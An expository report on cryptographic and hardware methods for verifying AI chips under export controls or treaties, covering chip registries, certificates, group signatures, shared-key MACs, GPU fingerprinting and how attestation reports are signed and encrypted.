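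A repaired chip keeps its key but may give different measurements. Nvidia can repair an H100 with a faulty memory channel by permanently switching that channel off with fuses. This changes measurements that attestation checks, and drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate. Attestation may then fail on an honest owner's chip, with an error that looks like tampering. If the repairer had to record the repair in the registry, the verifier could tell such a failure from a suspicious one.

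Scrapping is the easiest event to fake, because an owner could report a chip as destroyed, disconnect it from the network and keep using it in secret. The registry operator should therefore change the status to "scrapped" only after an independent party has received the chip or watched its destruction. The operator should also keep the old entry, so that if the key is used to answer a challenge again, the verifier can tell that the report was false.

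### Comparing certificates and registries

Storage is a minor concern, since a root key takes about 100 bytes however many chips Nvidia makes. For ten million chips, 32-byte hashes take 320 megabytes, and full entries of one kilobyte each take 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The main expense of a registry is keeping the entries correct as people sell, repair and scrap the chips.

Both methods work partly offline. A verifier with a stored root key can check a certificate chain without a network, but needs a connection to learn about recent revocations. For isolated sites, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a local installation that stores OCSP data and firmware reference values. Similarly, an inspector could carry a copy of the registry on a laptop. Stored data is only as recent as its last update, so the scheme needs a limit on how old a copy can be.

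Adding a second verifier is simple in principle because public keys are not secret. Nvidia can give the same root key or list to any number of verifiers without weakening the scheme, whereas each extra holder of a shared secret key could forge answers. In practice, a second verifier may still depend on the manufacturer. Intel's own attestation service can check evidence from Nvidia GPUs with a local verifier, but that verifier still gets its revocation statuses and reference values from Nvidia. Nvidia also announced that from 15 August 2025 users of its attestation services would need API keys, which it issues to registered accounts, so it could see which account asked about which certificate. A government that checks a rival's chips may not want an American company to know which chips it is checking, or to be able to refuse a reply. With a full copy of the registry, the government could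 do its lookups privately, but it would still need someone to supply updates.

With either method, the same identity key appears in every answer, so anyone who collects the answers can follow one chip over time. A registry also records the chip's owner and site. O'Gara and colleagues warn that giving regulators so much information and power could lead to misuse, restrict innovation or infringe on personal freedoms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests tracking only particular chips, or large quantities of them, where individuals have less privacy at stake. That should be practical for AI hardware, since very few people keep H100 servers at home.

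### Proving membership without naming the chip

Group signatures offer stronger privacy. Every chip in the group has a different private key, but the verifier checks all their signatures with one group public key. A valid signature proves that some member signed, without revealing which. The best-known version for hardware is Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which the Trusted Computing Group adopted for its security chips in the 2000s. In outline, it works like this:

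1. The chip chooses a secret number f. The issuer, normally the manufacturer or someone it authorises, confirms that the chip is genuine and signs f without seeing it. The result is a credential.
2. When a challenge arrives, the chip computes a pseudonym P = Bᶠ, where B is a public value. The calculation takes place in a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to recover f from P.
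3. The chip returns its report, P and a zero-knowledge proof, meaning a proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The statement is that the chip knows an f that fits both P and a valid credential.
4. The verifier checks the proof with the group public key.

The choice of B determines how much privacy the chip has. If B is random each time, nobody can link two answers from the same chip. If the chip calculates B from the verifier's name, one verifier sees the same pseudonym every time, but two verifiers cannot match their records.

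Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) is a variant of DAA that Intel used to attest secure enclaves on its processors. It adds a way to revoke a chip without knowing its secret. The issuer publishes a signature from the suspect chip, and every other chip must prove that it did not make that signature. This work grows with the number of published signatures. Intel has since moved its server processors to ordinary certificates.

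For AI verification, full anonymity would be a serious flaw, since a company could use one genuine chip to sign for a thousand. The verifier could fix B for a reporting period, so that each chip has exactly one pseudonym, and count the pseudonyms. A company could then prove that it had 10,000 genuine chips without disclosing their serial numbers. But the verifier could not look up where a particular chip should be, or notice that one had changed owners. Group signatures therefore seem more useful for checking a total declared under a treaty than for export controls, which depend on tracking individual chips.

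### Keys without chips

So far, we have assumed that the manufacturer registers every chip honestly. Suppose a government wants to hide 500 chips and its domestic manufacturer cooperates. The manufacturer generates 500 extra key pairs on an ordinary server and registers them as chips at a declared site. The server answers each challenge with a valid signature and a report that shows no violations. The manufacturer never registers the 500 real chips, which run somewhere else.

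Certificates give no protection, because the manufacturer signs the false keys itself. Comparing the number of registered keys with the number of chips produced would expose a large surplus of keys. Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers, each with room for 60 chips, and inspectors know only that between 78 and 82 percent of the chips work. The true output lies between 46,800 and 49,200 chips, so the manufacturer could add or omit hundreds of keys without leaving that range. Inspectors would get a tighter figure by counting finished chips after testing. Even an exact count would fail in the earlier example, because the 500 false keys offset the 500 missing chips.

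Physical audits do better, because the manufacturer cannot produce a chip that does not exist. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random from the registry and require the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within perhaps 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. If a fraction p of the entries in a large registry are false, a random sample of k finds at least one with probability

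1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A sample of 60 entries has about a 95 percent chance of including a false one if 5 percent of all entries are false. If 1 percent are false, the sample needs about 300 entries for the same chance.

An auditor who looks only at labels can still be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that, according to the indictment, the conspirators set out non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers as a first screen and cryptographic attestation of a powered-on chip as confirmation, which a replica would fail because it cannot sign a nonce. The auditor needs to connect directly to the chip, because a response sent through the owner's server could be signed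 with a key stored anywhere.

### Chips without registered keys

If the manufacturer leaves a chip off the registry, no check fails, because no verifier challenges that chip. Certificates do not help either, since a valid chain for one chip does not show how many others exist. The main defences are production counts and factory audits, which are plausible because the industry is concentrated. Ansari compares a chip registry to the accounting of nuclear material, and cites a 2023 figure of fewer than two dozen facilities making advanced chips below 14 nanometres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that it would be very difficult to build a secret factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. A government that already controls an advanced factory would find it easier to divert some of its output.

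Chips already in use are another gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that governments can cover new chips at supply-chain bottlenecks but must rely on self-reporting, intelligence work and whistleblowers to find existing ones, which is likely less reliable. Registration could partly avoid this problem, because Nvidia has certified a key for every Hopper GPU and could list those keys now if it kept the records. Many entries would have no buyer or site, but a verifier would at least know how many chips it had yet to find.

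Licensing could give owners a reason to register their chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that stop or slow down unless they receive a periodic licence containing their device number. If the licence issuer checked the registry first, an unregistered chip would soon become much less useful. This works against a smuggler or a careless reseller, but not against a manufacturer that can build chips without the licensing mechanism.

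### Public logs

A public append-only log makes registration harder to falsify later. Anyone can read the log, and its operator cannot change or remove old entries unnoticed. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose certificates that an authority should not have issued.

The log is usually a tree of hashes. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, level by level, until one hash remains, which it signs and publishes. Changing any old entry would change this final hash. To prove that a chip's key is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier uses these to recompute the final hash. A log of 1,048,576 chips has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Verifiers also have to compare the final hashes they receive, since a dishonest operator could otherwise show each of them a different log.

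Logging an entry does not prove that it is true. The manufacturer in the example could log its 500 false keys just as it logs real ones, though it could not quietly delete them before an audit or add them afterwards with an earlier date. If the manufacturer left a chip out of the log, an honest buyer of that chip could discover the omission, but a dishonest buyer would benefit from it and not report it.

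The log could keep customers' details private by publishing H(entry ‖ r), a hash of the entry combined with a random number r that only the registry and the authorised verifiers hold. If the hash left out r, a competitor could guess likely buyers and sites and hash each guess until one matched.

### A stolen signing key

A thief who copies a provisioning key can certify any key pair as belonging to a genuine chip, and every signature in the certificate chain will verify. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority for websites, similarly issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's domains.

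OCSP may catch a forged certificate that has an invented serial number. *On-line revocation checking requirements*, part of the rules for authorities that certify websites, forbids the status service from returning "good" for a serial number that the authority never issued. It also recommends that the authority watch for queries about such numbers, since they may reveal an attack. If Nvidia's service followed the same rule and the verifier accepted only "good", the forged certificate would fail. But in Nvidia's sample exchange, the query identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, not by the public key inside it, so a thief could copy the serial number from a genuine chip's certificate onto a forged one and receive "good".

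A verifier that looks up the key hash in a registry would detect this forgery, because the registry holds a different key for that serial number. To pass this check, the thief would also need the ability to add registry entries, so the manufacturer should keep that ability separate from the signing key. If the verifier accepts only keys in a public log, the thief must publish the false key there, and the manufacturer can find it by comparing the log with its production records.

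Requiring several signers makes the signing key harder to steal. In a threshold signature scheme, n parties each hold a share of the key, and any k of them can produce a signature. With k = 3 and n = 5, a thief has to steal three shares, and the factory can keep working if two parties are unavailable. Treaty partners could each insist on signing every registration, but this would also let either side block the other's chips. Extra signatures don't protect against false keys if the signers approve whatever list the manufacturer sends, so each signer, or an inspector it trusts, should challenge the finished chip before signing.

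Nvidia's network cards can already store a second party's certificates. If GPUs had the same feature, an importing country could test each chip on arrival and add its own certificate. A forger would then need signing keys from both Nvidia and that country.

A manufacturer that discovers a theft can revoke the stolen provisioning key, but this also invalidates the certificates of all the genuine chips signed with that key. Using a separate key for each factory limits the damage to one factory's output. A stolen root key would affect every chip, and OCSP could not repair the damage, because each verifier trusts its stored root without checking whether it has been revoked. Every verifier would have to install a new root, and the manufacturer would have to issue new certificates under it. A verifier with its own list of individual chip keys could still recognise the chips already on the list.

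## Registering shared secrets and hardware fingerprints

A verifier can publish a list of public keys, but it has to keep shared keys and hardware fingerprints secret. A hardware fingerprint records how one chip behaves in a test, since even chips of the same model behave slightly differently.

### Answering a challenge with a shared key

In the factory, the manufacturer writes a random 32-byte shared key K into the chip's fuses and enters a copy beside the chip's serial number in the verifier's database. When the verifier later sends a nonce N, the chip returns its report m and the tag

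t = HMAC(K, m ‖ N).

The verifier recomputes the tag from its own copy of K and compares the two. HMAC, which DICE can also use, hashes twice:

HMAC(K, x) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ x)).

Here a and b are fixed public constants, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. The outer hash stops attackers from extending a message and forging its tag. With a single SHA-256 hash, H(K ‖ x), anyone who had seen one tag could add data to the end of the message and calculate a valid tag for the longer version without knowing K.

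The secret keys of ten million chips take up 320 megabytes at 32 bytes each, the same as the key hashes in a public-key registry. But a thief who copies the secret keys can answer challenges for every chip, which the hashes would not allow.

With DICE, a shared key can also show which firmware a chip is running. The manufacturer would derive the secret s = HMAC(D, H(F)) from the device key D and the approved firmware F, and register s as the shared key. Altered firmware would receive a different secret, so its tags would fail verification. Someone who stole the verifier's database could impersonate the chips only until the next firmware update. But the manufacturer would have to keep a copy of every D and send the verifier a new list of secrets for each firmware version.

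### Deriving many keys from one

The verifier can avoid the database by deriving each chip's key from a single master key M:

Kᵢ = HMAC(M, i),

where i is the chip's serial number. The factory calculates Kᵢ once and writes it into the chip. The verifier stores only M and calculates Kᵢ again whenever that chip answers. An owner who extracts one chip's key cannot work back to M, or forward to the key of any other chip.

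Using a master key M saves memory, which is useful for a bus-ticket reader but less so for a verifier whose whole database would fit on a phone. It also makes a leak more serious, because a thief with M could impersonate every chip that M covers, including those the factory has not made yet. But M is only 32 bytes, so it is easier to guard than a database. The verifier could keep it in a hardware security module that calculates tags on request and never releases the key. An intruder who took over the computer connected to the module could still request tags, but only until the verifier shut them out. Changing the master key every few months of production would further limit the damage.

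Derivation is more useful when there are several verifiers. A chip with one secret Dᵢ can calculate a different key for each verifier v:

Kᵢ,ᵥ = HMAC(Dᵢ, v).

Two governments could then check the same chips, and neither could forge a chip's answer to the other. The chip needs no extra storage, but someone who knows every Dᵢ has to calculate each government's list. If a third government joined later, the manufacturer would need to have kept those secrets.

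### The example of SIM cards

Mobile networks have recognised phones by shared keys since the early 1990s, and IAPS suggests that location verification could borrow from the authentication used in 4G and 5G. In its original form, the method worked as follows:

1. The card's maker writes a 128-bit secret into the SIM card and sends a copy to the operator, which stores it in a database called the authentication centre.
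2. When the phone joins the network, the network sends it a random number.
3. The card combines the random number with its secret and returns a short response. It also calculates a session key for encrypting the phone's traffic.
4. The authentication centre does the same calculation, and the network admits the phone if the responses match.

Since 3G, the network has also had to prove to the SIM card that it holds the shared secret, which makes it harder to trick phones into connecting to a false base station.

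When a phone roams abroad, the foreign network can authenticate it without learning the secret on its SIM card. The home operator sends the network a random number, along with the correct response and a session key that work only for that number. The keeper of an AI chip's key K could do something similar for a second verifier. It could not send the correct tag, because nobody knows the chip's report in advance, but it could send a nonce N and a one-time key HMAC(K, N). The chip would compute the same one-time key and use it to tag the report. The second verifier could forge an answer to that nonce but to no other. It would still depend on the keeper, who would know when it was checking chips and could stop supplying nonces.

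IAPS gives Diameter, a protocol that carries authentication messages between 4G systems, as an example of what to borrow, but elsewhere lists it among protocols that attackers have long exploited. The calculation inside the SIM card seems a better model for AI chips than the network that carries the result.

A SIM card's owner can be an adversary too, for example by selling copies of the card. In 1998, researchers in California showed that COMP128, an algorithm many operators used, leaked the card's secret to anyone who sent it about 150,000 chosen challenges. An AI chip's owner could easily send that many, so the chip needs a function that reveals nothing about K however often the owner uses it. Cryptographers believe HMAC with a sound hash function meets this requirement.

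The keys may be easier to steal on the way from the factory to the verifier than from the chip. In 2015, *The Intercept* published leaked documents about a British and American intelligence operation to collect SIM keys in bulk. One target was Gemalto, a SIM card manufacturer. Gemalto concluded that its network had probably suffered an intrusion in 2010 and 2011, but that this could not have led to a massive theft of SIM keys. A list of keys for AI chips would be an obvious target for the same kind of operation.

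### How Intel uses shared secrets

Intel has used shared secrets to give processors public keys. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in an enclave, a region of memory that the rest of the computer's software cannot read. According to a slide presentation by Intel (2015), registration worked like this:

1. The factory generates a unique key for each processor, burns it into the fuses and keeps a copy in a database.
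2. After the sale, an enclave supplied by Intel contacts Intel's server and proves that the processor holds a key from the database.
3. The processor generates a private attestation key, and the server certifies it.
4. The processor signs its reports with the attestation key, and outsiders check them with a public key.

The shared secret is therefore needed only for registration. A customer that checks reports never receives it and cannot forge an answer.

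The same presentation describes how the keys change when Intel fixes a security flaw. Let R be the initial secret, f a one-way function and n the highest version number the design allows. The processor calculates the key for version v by applying f to R n − v times:

Kᵥ = fⁿ⁻ᵛ(R).

If n is 20, the key for version 7 takes 13 applications of f. A thief who steals that key can apply f once more to get the key for version 6, but cannot reverse f to get the key for version 8. Installing the fix therefore gives the chip a key the thief cannot calculate, without changing the fuses. A verifier with R could calculate the key for any version, so this method would also work for an AI chip that answers with MACs.

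SGX originally used the EPID group signature scheme, but Intel planned to end its EPID attestation service in April 2025. The certificates that replaced it can still depend on shared secrets. On a server with several processors, the keys that the processors share are created when the machine is assembled, so the factory has no record of them. Intel therefore requires the machine to register with a service that first checks that each processor is genuine and in good standing. According to Intel, the service receives the machine's keys in encrypted form, stores the root keys, and uses them to derive the public keys that go into the certificates.

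Anyone who can derive a public key from a root secret can normally also derive the private key. A government that accepted one of these certificates would therefore be relying on Intel to keep its database secure and not use it for forgery. The certificate would look much the same if the private key had never left the processor, so an AI treaty that required public-key certificates would need a separate rule about what the manufacturer may store.

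Intel's processors also contain a secret called the Root Seal Key. Intel says it removes all traces of this key from its systems after burning it into the fuses. This protects customers' stored data from a later theft at Intel, but it relies on Intel deleting the key. O'Gara and colleagues recommended generating keys on the chip to avoid relying on deletion.

Intel uses MACs for messages that stay within one processor. An enclave can prove its identity to another enclave with a MAC, using a key derived from the processor's secrets. A special enclave then checks the MAC and replaces it with a signature that outsiders can verify. AI hardware could work the same way, with MACs between the accelerator and a security module in the same package, and a signature on any report that leaves the package.

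### Forgery and theft by way of the verifier

The verifier can forge tags, but this does no harm if the verifier uses the answers only for its own decisions, since it would gain nothing by deceiving itself. For example, a mobile operator checks SIM cards to decide whom to connect.

Treaty verification is different because a government may need to convince others. Suppose government A accuses government B of running unapproved firmware on 400 chips, and presents 400 tagged reports. B replies that A made them up, and a court has no way to tell. A neutral arbiter could hold its own key for each chip, and the chip would then add a second tag that A can forward but cannot forge. Both governments would have to trust the arbiter, which would have to protect its own database of keys. A signature would settle the dispute without an arbiter.

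Someone who steals the verifier's database of secrets can compromise a whole fleet at once. In 2011, intruders broke into the security company RSA, which made SecurID tokens, small devices that displayed login codes calculated from a secret shared with a server. The intruders took information about the tokens, and attackers later used it against the defence company Lockheed Martin. RSA offered to replace customers' tokens, but an AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so replacing millions of them would not be feasible. Intel's method of changing keys with each version would not help if the thief had the initial secrets.

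A manufacturer could reduce this risk by giving each chip two keys and storing a copy of each in a different country. If the verifier required a correct tag under each key, a thief would have to break into both databases. However, the two institutions holding the databases would have to be online and cooperating for every check.

### Speed and quantum computers

The first advantage of a MAC is speed. A server might need 100 microseconds to check a signature and one microsecond to check a tag. At those rates, one processor core could check ten million signatures in about 17 minutes, or ten million tags in 10 seconds. Either would be fast enough for a daily check.

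Speed matters more on the chip, where a small security processor may take several milliseconds to sign. A verifier that estimates distance from delay can subtract a fixed signing time, but must allow for any variation. Each millisecond of variation adds about 100 kilometres to the possible distance, because the signal could have spent half of it travelling each way. A MAC takes so little time that its variation is negligible.

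MACs also resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could calculate an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the public key, which the registry distributes. Grover's algorithm, the best known general quantum attack, reduces the search for a 256-bit shared key from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to carry out.

However, new signature schemes offer similar protection, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published standards for them in 2024. The smallest signature in one of them, ML-DSA, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature and 32 for a MAC. An extra two kilobytes is a small addition to a daily report, and it provides evidence that the verifier cannot forge. Signatures therefore seem the better choice for AI treaties, and MACs for internal messages or for a single verifier that never has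 to prove anything to others.

### Circuits that answer many challenges

A fingerprint is meant to be harder to copy than a stored key, because it comes from the physical structure of the whole chip.

Some physical unclonable functions (PUFs) regenerate a single key at start-up, as described earlier. Others produce a separate answer to each of a vast number of challenges. In an arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race through a chain of stages. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals go straight through a stage or swap paths, and a circuit at the end records which arrived first. Small differences in the wires and transistors make the result differ from chip to chip.

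A chain of 64 stages accepts 2⁶⁴ challenges, far too many to record. But the delays simply add up. The difference between the two arrival times is

Δ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄ + w₆₅,

where each x is +1 or −1, calculated from the challenge, and each w depends on the delays in one particular chip. The answer is 1 if Δ is positive and 0 if it is not. An attacker therefore needs to estimate only 65 numbers. A simple machine-learning program can do this from a few thousand recorded answers and then predict nearly all the others.

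*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) lists countermeasures such as limiting the number of answers anyone can see, hashing the challenges and keeping the raw answers on the chip. Its own design puts the race in the interposer, the layer of silicon that connects the separate pieces of a modern processor. In simulations, machine-learning attacks guessed 47 percent of the answers correctly, about the same as tossing a coin. The design authenticates components within a package rather than to a distant verifier. It also needs an interposer with reconfigurable wiring, which is still mainly a research topic.

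### Fingerprinting 24 H200s

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, describe a fingerprint that needs no special circuit. It is a program that runs on an ordinary Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100. They propose the following procedure:

1. Before the sale, the manufacturer chooses a set of random numbers, called seeds, and keeps them secret.
2. It runs the program on each chip with each seed and records the results.
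3. After the sale, a trusted server sends the chip a seed that it has not used before.
4. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the result.
5. The server compares the result with its records to identify the chip, and uses the response time to limit how far away it can be.

Like a nonce, a new seed for each challenge prevents replay.

The program makes parts of the GPU race each other. An H200 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, each a group of processing cores that can work independently. In each round, the seed selects one thread (a single sequence of instructions) in every multiprocessor and gives it a pseudorandom delay. The threads then race to add 1 to a shared counter, and each records the number it finds, which shows its place in the race. The program runs many rounds and joins the results into one list. Tee and Happel adapted the race from earlier work by Hohentanner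 and colleagues, adding the seeds, a warm-up and other changes to reduce noise.

The results vary a little even on the same chip, so the server looks for the closest match. It measures the distance between two fingerprints a and b by adding up the differences between their entries:

d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + …

For example, suppose that four multiprocessors on chip A finish in places 2, 1, 4, 3 in one run and 2, 1, 3, 4 in another. The distance between these runs is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. If the places on chip B are 4, 2, 1, 3, its distance from the first run is 2 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6. The server would correctly match A's second run to A.

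Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the program on each one ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered records and the other two as answers to be identified. They then repeated the analysis for the other ways of dividing the runs.

| Method | Correctly identified | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
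| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

In a separate test of 8 GPUs with 16 seeds, the fingerprints from different seeds were clearly distinct, so an owner couldn't pass off a saved fingerprint from one seed as the fingerprint from another.

These are good results for a program that runs on unmodified hardware, but the test was easier than real verification because every answer came from one of the 24 registered GPUs and the server only had to pick the closest match. A real server also has to reject answers from chips or simulations that are not in its records. Since even those answers will have a closest match, the server would need a maximum distance beyond which it rejects an answer. Lowering that limit would exclude more substitutes but also reject more genuine answers from honest owners.

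### How much location the running time gives away

Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which is very long for a method that measures distance by delay. If the running time can vary by 1 percent, the server cannot account for 29 milliseconds of the round trip, and the signal could spend an extra 14.5 milliseconds travelling each way. IAPS puts the speed of a signal in optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip could be 2,900 kilometres farther away than it appears.

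| Uncertainty in running time | Unexplained delay | Possible extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9 ms | 290 km |
| 1% | 29 ms | 2,900 km |
| 5% | 145 ms | 14,500 km |
| 6.9% | 200 ms | 20,000 km |

Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might gain time by overclocking the chip (running it faster than its normal speed) or by improving the program. An owner who made the program run 7 percent faster could in theory put the chip anywhere on Earth, even halfway round it, and still answer on time if the cable were direct enough.

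A shorter program would help, because a 1 percent variation in a 29-millisecond run would amount to only 29 kilometres. But it would also provide about a hundredth as many rounds to tell chips apart. The server could perhaps recover the accuracy by sending 100 short challenges, revealing each new seed only after receiving the previous answer. The owner could not accumulate small gains across challenges, and the server could combine all 100 fingerprints to identify the chip. Somebody would have to test whether such short runs are consistent enough.

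A dedicated circuit would be much faster than the program. In simulations by Tashdid and colleagues, authentication took tens of nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel a few metres through fibre. But the manufacturer would have to add the circuit to new chips, whereas the program can run on existing ones.

### A limited supply of challenges

A verifier with a shared key can calculate the correct answer to any nonce, but one that uses fingerprints can check only the seeds that the manufacturer recorded, and it should use each seed only once. A daily challenge for five years would require 1,825 seeds. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, as in the experiment, registration would take almost 12 hours per chip. A factory making 10,000 chips a day would need to have about 4,900 chips running the program at any one time. A weekly challenge would require only 260 seeds and less than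 two hours per chip.

Fingerprint records also take more space than keys. The server can't store just a hash of each fingerprint, because two slightly different runs would produce unrelated hashes. If each fingerprint took 100 kilobytes, storing one for each of 1,825 seeds on each of ten million chips would take about 1.8 petabytes, nearly six million times as much as the shared keys.

All of these records must stay secret. A thief who copied the fingerprints could answer the challenges without the chip. A dishonest owner would need only the seeds, because it could run all 1,825 on its own chip in about an hour and a half, save the answers on a server at the declared site, and ship the chip abroad. Fingerprints remove the need to protect a key inside the chip, but the verifier's database remains as sensitive as a database of shared keys. To share the work with another verifier, the first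 verifier would have to hand over some of its unused seeds.

A fingerprint also cannot authenticate a report, as a MAC can. The manufacturer chooses the seeds years before the chip produces its report, so the fingerprint cannot depend on what the report contains. An owner could therefore return a genuine fingerprint with a false compute-counter reading. A fingerprint could confirm which chip is present, but the verifier would still need a key to authenticate what the chip reports.

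### Scale, stability and simulation

Tee and Happel treat the method as a proof of concept and expect that larger fleets would need more fingerprints per chip. If the single-run error rate stayed at 1.2 percent, a check of 100,000 chips would misidentify about 1,200. Paired runs produced no errors, but with so few GPUs the confidence interval still allows an error rate of 1.5 percent.

*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence from a larger group of devices. Its program runs in a web browser and gives one part of the GPU a slow task while the others do quick ones. It times this for different parts in turn to build a profile of the GPU. The researchers collected almost 371,000 fingerprints from over 2,500 volunteers' devices over several months. Adding the profile to an existing method of tracking browsers increased the median time it could follow a device by up to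 67 percent. This suggests that some manufacturing differences persist for months under everyday conditions. However, the devices had 1,605 different GPU configurations, so many of them were easy to tell apart, whereas a verifier of AI chips might have to distinguish 100,000 chips of the same model.

AI chips also run hot for years, and owners move, restart and repair them. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that their hardware fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and changes in temperature. They suggest recording each chip under a range of conditions or modelling how its fingerprint drifts. Either would make honest owners' answers easier to recognise. But if the server accepts a wider range of answers to allow for ageing, a substitute chip is more likely to pass.

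The hardest question is whether an owner could simulate the chip. The usual defences for PUFs limit how many answers an attacker sees, but here the owner has the chip and can run the program on millions of seeds it chooses. It could use the results to train a model that predicts the answer to a new seed, and an owner of AI hardware is unusually well equipped to do so. The race in an H200 is much more complicated than an arbiter PUF, so no short formula like the one above is known to describe it. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that prediction is infeasible.

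Tee and Happel propose repeatedly trying to break the method, preferably using Nvidia's knowledge of how the GPU works. They also suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who learned to predict the answers to some might still fail on the next. The manufacturer would have to run every program on each chip before selling it, so that the server has a reference to compare later answers with. Once the server sends a program to one owner, that owner can study it and share it with others, so the number of unfamiliar programs would shrink over the life of the chips. Adding new ones would require an inspector to have trusted access to the chips.

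### Checking GPU code by its running time

Researchers had used timing to verify GPUs before, for a different purpose. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, wanted to confirm which code was running on an Nvidia A100, an older model than the H100, without relying on a secret inside the GPU. Their system works as follows:

1. A verifier in an SGX enclave on the host computer loads a checking program onto the GPU and sends it random challenges.
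2. The program uses the challenges to calculate a checksum over its own code.
3. The verifier calculates the same checksum and measures how long the GPU took.
4. If the answer is correct and on time, the enclave and the GPU agree on a shared key.
5. The checking program hashes the user's code to confirm that it is unmodified, and then runs it.

An attacker could alter the program but keep a clean copy elsewhere in memory and calculate the checksum from that copy. Redirecting each memory access takes extra instructions, and the program is designed so that these cause a measurable delay. The program occupies all the multiprocessors and as many registers (the fastest storage on the GPU) as possible. Altered code that needs more registers has to use shared memory, where an access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4.

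The method requires the verifier to sit in the same machine, about 500 nanoseconds from the GPU, and to know the GPU's exact model and clock speed. Ivanov and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot substitute a faster GPU or physically attack the chip, but an owner trying to defeat AI verification might do either. Over the internet, ordinary variations in delay would hide the timing difference between honest and altered code.

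SAGE also does not identify individual chips, because every A100 with the same configuration should give the same checksum in the same time. It generates random numbers for its keys from races between threads, whereas Tee and Happel look for the part of a race's outcome that repeats from run to run. The GPU needs no built-in secret, but a distant verifier relies on the attestation key that Intel certified using the secret in the processor's fuses to confirm that the enclave is genuine.

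## How an attestation message is signed and encrypted

An attestation report passes through equipment that the owner controls before it reaches the verifier. The chip signs the report so that nobody can change it unnoticed, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading it.

### The fields of a report

A chip that reports its computing as well as its firmware might send these fields (the details are invented):

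| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 3 | Telling the verifier how to read the rest |
| Chip identity | Key hash 7b1e…c04d | Finding the registry entry |
| Verifier | Inspectorate A | Showing whom the report is for |
| Nonce | 32 random bytes from the verifier | Showing that the answer is fresh |
| Measurements | 64 hashes | Comparing firmware and settings with approved values |
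| Compute counter | 3.1 × 10²¹ operations | Checking how much computing the chip has done |
| Channel | Hash of the key exchange | Tying the report to one connection |
| Signature | 96 bytes | Proving that the attestation key signed everything above |

If V is the verifier's name and c is the channel hash, the signature is

σ = Sign(sk, m ‖ N ‖ V ‖ c).

Each field needs a fixed or stated length. Otherwise a counter of 12 followed by a setting of 3 would give the same string as a counter of 1 followed by a setting of 23, and one signature would be valid for both reports.

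The sender encrypts the finished message. Public-key encryption works only for short messages. A 2,048-bit RSA key can encrypt about 190 bytes, whereas 64 hashes of 48 bytes each take up 3,072 bytes. The sender therefore encrypts the message with a random symmetric key and encrypts that key with the verifier's public key. The usual symmetric method, AES-GCM, also produces a tag that lets the verifier detect alterations, but the tag shows only that the message came from someone who knew the symmetric key.

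### "Encrypting with the private key"

People sometimes describe signing as "encrypting with the private key". The phrase comes from RSA, in which signing and encrypting both raise a number to a power and keep the remainder after division. In a toy example, the key pair has the divisor 33, the public exponent 3 and the private exponent 7, and the message is the number 4.

- To encrypt, anyone computes 4³ mod 33 = 31. Only the holder of the private exponent can recover the message, by computing 31⁷ mod 33 = 4.
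- To sign, the holder of the private exponent computes 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. Anyone can check the signature by computing 16³ mod 33 = 4.

The signature does not keep the message secret, because the manufacturer gives out the public key at registration. Real RSA signatures also add hashing and padding. The comparison to encryption fails altogether for elliptic-curve signatures, because checking one shows only whether it is valid and does not recover a message.

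Encrypting to the verifier's public key has the opposite properties. Only the verifier can read the report, but anyone could have written it. Suppose a scheme requires encryption and no signature, and an owner wants to hide that a chip is running altered firmware:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, which arrives at the owner's host computer.
2. A laptop writes a report containing the chip's serial number, the approved hashes, a low counter reading and the nonce.
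3. The laptop encrypts the report with the verifier's public key and sends it.
4. The verifier decrypts the report, finds the right nonce and the approved hashes, and accepts it.

The owner didn't need the chip. If the scheme also required a signature, the laptop would fail at step 3 because it doesn't have the chip's private key.

### What the signature has to cover

The nonce has to be inside the signed data. Otherwise the owner could save a signed report from a day when the chip ran approved firmware and resend it with each new nonce.

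The signature also covers the verifier's name, which prevents one verifier from impersonating a chip to another. Suppose that governments A and B both check chips, and that A poses as a chip to B. B sends a nonce, A passes it to a real chip as its own challenge, and the chip returns a signed report encrypted to A. A decrypts the report, re-encrypts it to B and sends it on. B would accept the report if the signature covered only the contents and the nonce. With the name included, B can see that the chip prepared the report for A.

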